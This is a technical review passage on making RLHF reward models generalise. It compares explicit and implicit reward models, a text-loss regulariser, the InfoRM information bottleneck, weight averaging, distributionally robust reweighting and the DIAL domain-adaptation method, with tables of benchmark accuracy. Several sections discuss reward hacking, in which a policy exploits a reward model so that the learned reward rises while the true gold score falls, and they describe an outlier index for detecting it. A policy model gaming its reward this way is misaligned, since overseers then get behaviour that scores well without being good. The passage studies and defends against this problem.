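The researchers compared explicit and implicit reward models on prompts that ask whether a language model agrees with a statement. One chosen response was "A truthful reply is yes", and one rejected response was "My judgement: no". The paraphrases included "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". Across four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, both kinds of reward model were right on every pair in the original wording. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still right on every pair,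 while the implicit ones were right only 2 percent of the time.

Before any reward training, the backbone language models already encoded much of the information needed to rank paraphrased responses correctly. Razin and colleagues found the direction in these models' hidden vectors that best separated chosen from rejected responses. That direction correctly ranked all the paraphrased pairs for models already tuned to follow instructions, and about 97 percent for the others.

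### Rewording, translation and new subjects

A larger experiment used six language models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and 2,000 comparisons of general chat from UltraFeedback. Training could change the whole network, as in the test with "yes" and "no" answers. GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the test responses. The table shows average accuracy over the six models and three random seeds.

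| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Maths (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |

On the paraphrases, the explicit reward model was more accurate in all 18 comparisons between models with the same backbone and seed. But paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds by between 6 and 7 points, and translation lowered it more for the explicit models than for the implicit ones, so these averages don't show that implicit models lose more accuracy when the wording changes. The implicit models did worse mainly because they were already less accurate on ordinary test data. Razin and colleagues attribute that deficit to the same cause, since even ordinary test responses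 express familiar kinds of content in different words.

Their second experiment separates the two effects. After training on 1,000 comparisons of maths solutions from RewardMATH, explicit and implicit reward models both scored 97 percent on ordinary test data. On RewardBench's maths questions, which the researchers treat as a change of wording, the explicit models scored 98.8 percent and the implicit models 51.5 percent.

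On the same RewardBench maths test, the chat-trained implicit models in the table scored 22 points higher than the explicit ones, so neither design is better at judging maths in general. The implicit models even scored lower on this test after training on maths than after training on chat. On code, they scored higher than the explicit models in both experiments. Razin and colleagues explain why implicit models generalise poorly to new wording, but leave open why they sometimes transfer better to new subjects.

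### Is it harder to judge if you also have to write?

Earlier researchers had suggested another reason why implicit reward models are weak. Raising the reward such a model gives a correct answer also raises the probability that the language model writes that answer. If solving a problem is harder than checking a solution, an implicit model seems to have the harder task.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin of δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). When δ equals β, this limit is about 2.7. A language model that solves a problem once in a million attempts could therefore learn to rank solutions perfectly and still solve the problem fewer than three times in a million.

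They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. They trained reward models based on Pythia, an open language model with one billion parameters, on 1,000 networks of ten points. On 200 new networks, the implicit model picked the valid route 99.3 percent of the time and the explicit model 98.0 percent. When asked to write routes, the implicit model produced no valid one for any training or test network.

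Two other differences between implicit and explicit rewards did not explain the gap between them. An implicit reward depends on the hidden vectors at every word and subtracts the reference model's log-probability, while an explicit reward does neither. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap remained when the researchers gave the explicit head the vectors from every word, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

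### Keeping the ability to write text

An explicit reward model starts training with a random head. The gradient for a response's hidden vector is initially a multiple of this random head, so training pushes the vectors of chosen responses one way along an arbitrary direction and those of rejected responses the other way. Yang and colleagues build on earlier work showing that this can distort pretrained features and reduce accuracy on out-of-distribution data.

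Their remedy is to keep the language model's original output head alongside the new reward head. Both use the same hidden vectors, and training minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{text}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y^+\mid x)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function. The second loss falls when the model gives the chosen response a higher probability, so the hidden vectors must remain useful for writing text. Yang and colleagues derive a similar loss by training a reward model against an imaginary policy that tries to exploit it. They then loosen the link between that policy and the reward, so the derivation motivates the method without proving that it works.

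The table gives accuracy for reward models based on the two-billion-parameter Gemma. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot answers. Neither dataset was part of training.

| Comparisons | Method | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Standard | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| | Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
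| | With text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Standard | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| | Ensemble of three | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| | With text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

The text loss helped more on the unfamiliar datasets than on the familiar one, as expected from a better inductive bias. It also beat the ensemble in five of six cases (three test sets at two dataset sizes) and required training only one model instead of three. Two common remedies for overfitting, label smoothing and a required margin between the two rewards, gave no consistent benefit.

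### Discarding what the labels don't need

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, take almost the opposite approach and remove information from the hidden representation. Let X be the prompt and response, S a compressed representation of them, and Y the human preference. They maximise

$$I(S;Y)-\beta\,I(X;S\mid Y),$$

where I is *mutual information*, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards S for predicting the preference. The second penalises everything else that S records about the text.

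Neither term can be calculated exactly, so the model uses an approximation. For each entry of S, the backbone outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the reward depends on a random draw from that Gaussian. The penalty for an entry is its KL divergence from a standard Gaussian,

$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+s^2-1-\log s^2\big).$$

An entry with μ = 0 and s = 1 for every response carries no information and adds no penalty, while an entry with μ = 2 and s = 0.5 adds a penalty of 2.3. Training keeps a detail of the text only if the detail improves the predicted preferences by more than β times the penalty it adds.

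This bottleneck selects features that predict the labels, whatever people's reasons for choosing those labels. If people chose longer answers slightly more often, length can pass through. The method should therefore work better against noise and accidental details than against a consistent bias in the judgements. Developers can correct a known bias directly, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing a single bias redirects optimisation pressure elsewhere.

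Miao and colleagues tested their reward models by using them to train a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy. A seven-billion-parameter gold model provided the labels and the final scores. With a standard reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, the learned reward rose while the gold score fell. With the bottleneck, both kept rising, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Those labels were flipped at random, which suits the method because random flips have no consistent pattern to learn. On a dataset of real requests for help, GPT-4 also preferred the responses of policies trained with the bottleneck.

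The compressed representation, S, can also help detect when a policy is exploiting the reward model. Miao and colleagues found that when exploitation began, many of the policy's responses became outliers in S relative to the original policy's responses. They didn't see this pattern in a standard reward model. They used the outliers to build an index that developers could use to stop training early. Unlike ensemble disagreement, this signal doesn't require several reward models to make different mistakes.

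### Averaging weights instead of rewards

An ensemble averages the rewards of several models. WARM, a 2024 method by Ramé and colleagues, instead averages the weights of several reward models trained from the same pretrained model. This produces a single network, so scoring a response takes no more compute than usual.

Averaging weights and averaging rewards give the same result for linear heads on one frozen backbone, but not for deeper networks. Suppose a feature contributes a × b to the reward, where a and b are weights in successive layers. One model has learned the feature (a = b = 1) and another has not (a = b = 0). Averaging their rewards gives 0.5, while averaging their weights gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If both models have learned the feature, it contributes 1 either way. Averaging weights can therefore do more than averaging rewards to suppress the quirks of a single training run,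 but it does not correct mistakes common to every run.

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that Ramé and colleagues found that the averaged model performed better than an ensemble on out-of-distribution data, but call model merging a heuristic that fails under mild distribution shift.

### Training for the worst nearby data

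Mandal and colleagues propose to prepare for a shift explicitly. Their reward model minimises its loss on the worst distribution within a distance ρ of the training data:

$$\min_r\;\max_{D:\,d(D,D_{\text{train}})\le\rho}\;\mathcal L_{\text{reward}}(r,D).$$

In practice, they reweight the comparisons in each batch. The distance d is the share of the total weight that moves. In a batch of ten comparisons with ρ = 0.2, the two with the lowest loss lose all their weight, and the weight of the one with the highest loss triples. With ρ = 1, the comparison with the highest loss gets all the weight.

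On RewardBench, the average over five runs with the two-billion-parameter Gemma rose from 72.3 to 72.9 at ρ = 0.2, a gain about the size of the statistical error. The reasoning score rose from 66.8 to 71.4, but the difficult chat score fell from 45.0 to 42.5, and the fall is statistically clearer than the rise. The average fell to 61.0 at ρ = 0.4 and to 46.4 at ρ = 1. Mandal and colleagues attribute these larger drops to the very wide range of shifts that the model then has to withstand. Wrong labels may also contribute, since a mislabelled pair is likely to have a high loss and so gets extra weight.

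The paper also highlights a 23-point gain on one group of reasoning questions at ρ = 0.4, but this comes from a single run that wasn't typical. Across five runs at that setting, the average reasoning score was 52.1, well below that of standard training.

Reweighting prepares a reward model only for new mixtures of comparisons that people have already made. It may help, for example, if subjects that are rare in the training data later become common.

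### Making two kinds of text look alike

Unlabelled text from the new setting is often available. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use such text in a method called DIAL, which puts two heads on the backbone. The reward head learns from labelled comparisons in the original domain. The second head, the *critic*, learns to tell the hidden vectors of the two domains apart, while the backbone learns to make them indistinguishable.

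The critic estimates the *Wasserstein distance* W, which is the smallest average distance that one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. Wu and Choudhury prove that

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}\le\text{error}_{\text{original}}+\frac K2\,W,$$

where K limits how quickly the reward can change with its input. Training reduces both terms on the right.

They tested DIAL on four shifts with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table compares DIAL with training on the original labels alone, the text loss of Yang and colleagues, and a reward model trained with labels from the new domain. The first three rows show accuracy, averaged over several datasets or splits, and the last row shows rank correlation with essay grades.

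| Original to new domain | Original labels only | With text loss | DIAL | Labels from new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% | 61% | 66% | 66% |
| Formal to noisy internet text | 67% | 65% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full set | 84% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| Short arguments to long essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

On the translated texts, DIAL did as well as a reward model trained on labels in the new language. Access to extra text doesn't explain the gains in the first three rows, because another baseline that learned to predict the next word in the same unlabelled texts did no better there than training on the original labels alone. But on the essays, that baseline and the text loss matched DIAL, and all three did far worse than a model trained on essay grades.

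These results also weaken the case for the text loss, which lowered accuracy in three of the four settings. Wu and Choudhury may have tuned it less carefully than their own method, but its benefits don't appear under every kind of shift.

DIAL assumes that people's preferences have the same basis in both domains and that only the surface of the text differs. Training reduces the distance between the two domains' hidden vectors, but a small distance is a good sign only if the vectors still encode what people care about. Suppose a robot used this method with labelled walks on lava-free ground and unlabelled walks on ground with lava. The backbone could learn to make the two indistinguishable by representing lava as ordinary ground, which would make both the reward and any uncertainty estimate based on those vectors misleading.

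### Reward models that answer in words

A reward model can also give its judgement as text. Razin and colleagues tested a simple *generative* version by asking the language model whether a response is correct and using the probability of "Yes" as the reward. After training on chat, it scored almost the same as a linear head: 66.6 percent versus 66.5 on reworded and translated responses, and 61.6 percent versus 62.1 on new subjects.

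This version answers without reasoning first. Models that write out their reasoning can be much more accurate. On RM-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 beat the ordinary reward model of Xu and colleagues by a wide margin, but it is also far larger and was trained differently, so this comparison doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed. Writing out a judgement doesn't remove the sensitivity to wording either, since *reWordBench* found substantial losses in models that do so.

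To isolate the effect of reasoning, an experiment would have to keep the backbone, comparisons and training budget the same. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), which covers rule-governed decisions, does this for a related question. It compares three reward models that share a nine-billion-parameter backbone and are trained on the same data for the same number of passes. One receives only the final decision, and the other two also receive the reasoning behind it. The models therefore differ in the reasoning they are given, rather than in whether they generate reasoning before giving a score.

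### Can scale and better data replace these choices?

A larger backbone and more or cleaner comparisons might matter more than all these methods. Yang and colleagues varied the backbone, the amount of data and the loss in the same study, so their effects can be compared. The table shows average RewardBench scores, with a linear head for the models that use the text loss.

| Backbone | Comparisons | Standard | With text loss |
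|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion | 40,000 | 64.5 | 69.5 |
| | 400,000 | 68.2 | 71.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 40,000 | 68.2 | 78.3 |
| | 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.5 |

For both backbones, the text loss with 40,000 comparisons beat standard training with 400,000, so in this experiment changing the loss helped more than using ten times as many labels. The backbone mattered even more in most cases. With the text loss, moving from Gemma to Mistral added 8 to 9 points at either dataset size, although the two models differ in pretraining as well as size. This fits *RewardUQ*'s finding that the starting model mattered more than the uncertainty method.

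The objection is still partly right, because the benefit of the text loss shrank as the data grew, falling from 10.1 to 3.2 points for Mistral. In a separate test with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and one of the largest public preference datasets, the method scored 87.0, compared with 84.7 for an existing reward model with the same backbone and data. The tenfold saving may not hold for a developer who already has millions of comparisons.

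Some of these differences may also be noise. The published tables have no error bars, and small changes to the model could affect scores a great deal. For example, with 40,000 comparisons and the Gemma backbone, the text-loss model scored 77.0 on reasoning with a linear head and 61.5 with a nonlinear one.

The difference between explicit and implicit rewards also persisted at larger scale. The 18 comparisons on paraphrases included the eight-billion-parameter model, and the explicit version did better there too. The comparison between explicit and implicit rewards is unusually well controlled, since the backbone, data and loss were the same. Studies of the other methods mostly hold the data and backbone fixed but not the computation, because the text loss adds a second objective, an ensemble trains several models, and DIAL trains a critic and processes extra text.

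### From benchmark scores to trained policies

A more accurate reward model is useful for training only if the resulting policy improves. Yang and colleagues tested this with reward models trained on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model. When Mistral-based reward models picked the best of up to 405 responses, the gold score rose by about 1.5 with the text loss and 0.5 with standard training. In policy training, the gold score soon began to fall with the standard reward models but kept rising with the text loss. When a quarter of the labels were flipped, most other methods overoptimised more severely, but the gold score still did not decline significantly with the text loss.

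The gold model was a fine-tuned Mistral model. A text loss that preserves Mistral's original features may make it easier for a reward model to imitate a gold model that started from similar features, which would exaggerate the benefit. This can't be the whole explanation, because the text loss also helped the reward models based on Gemma. Human judges or a gold model from a different family would provide a stronger test.

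Mandal and colleagues trained policies on their reward models with 5,000 examples, using the same ρ for both stages. They scored each policy by how often it gave a higher probability to the preferred response in a pair than to the rejected one.

| ρ | Reward model on RewardBench | Policy on HHH-Alignment | Policy on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.3 | 66.9% | 59.9% |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 68.1% | 61.6% |
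| 0.2 | 72.9 | 66.2% | 59.5% |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 66.4% | 59.6% |

The setting with the best reward models produced slightly worse policies than standard training. The setting with the worst reward models, which averaged below 50 on RewardBench, produced policies almost as good. Either the short training hardly changed the policies, or ranking pairs of existing responses is a poor measure of what a policy has learned. Scoring the responses that the policies write would be a more direct test, because a reward model is most likely to fail on those responses.
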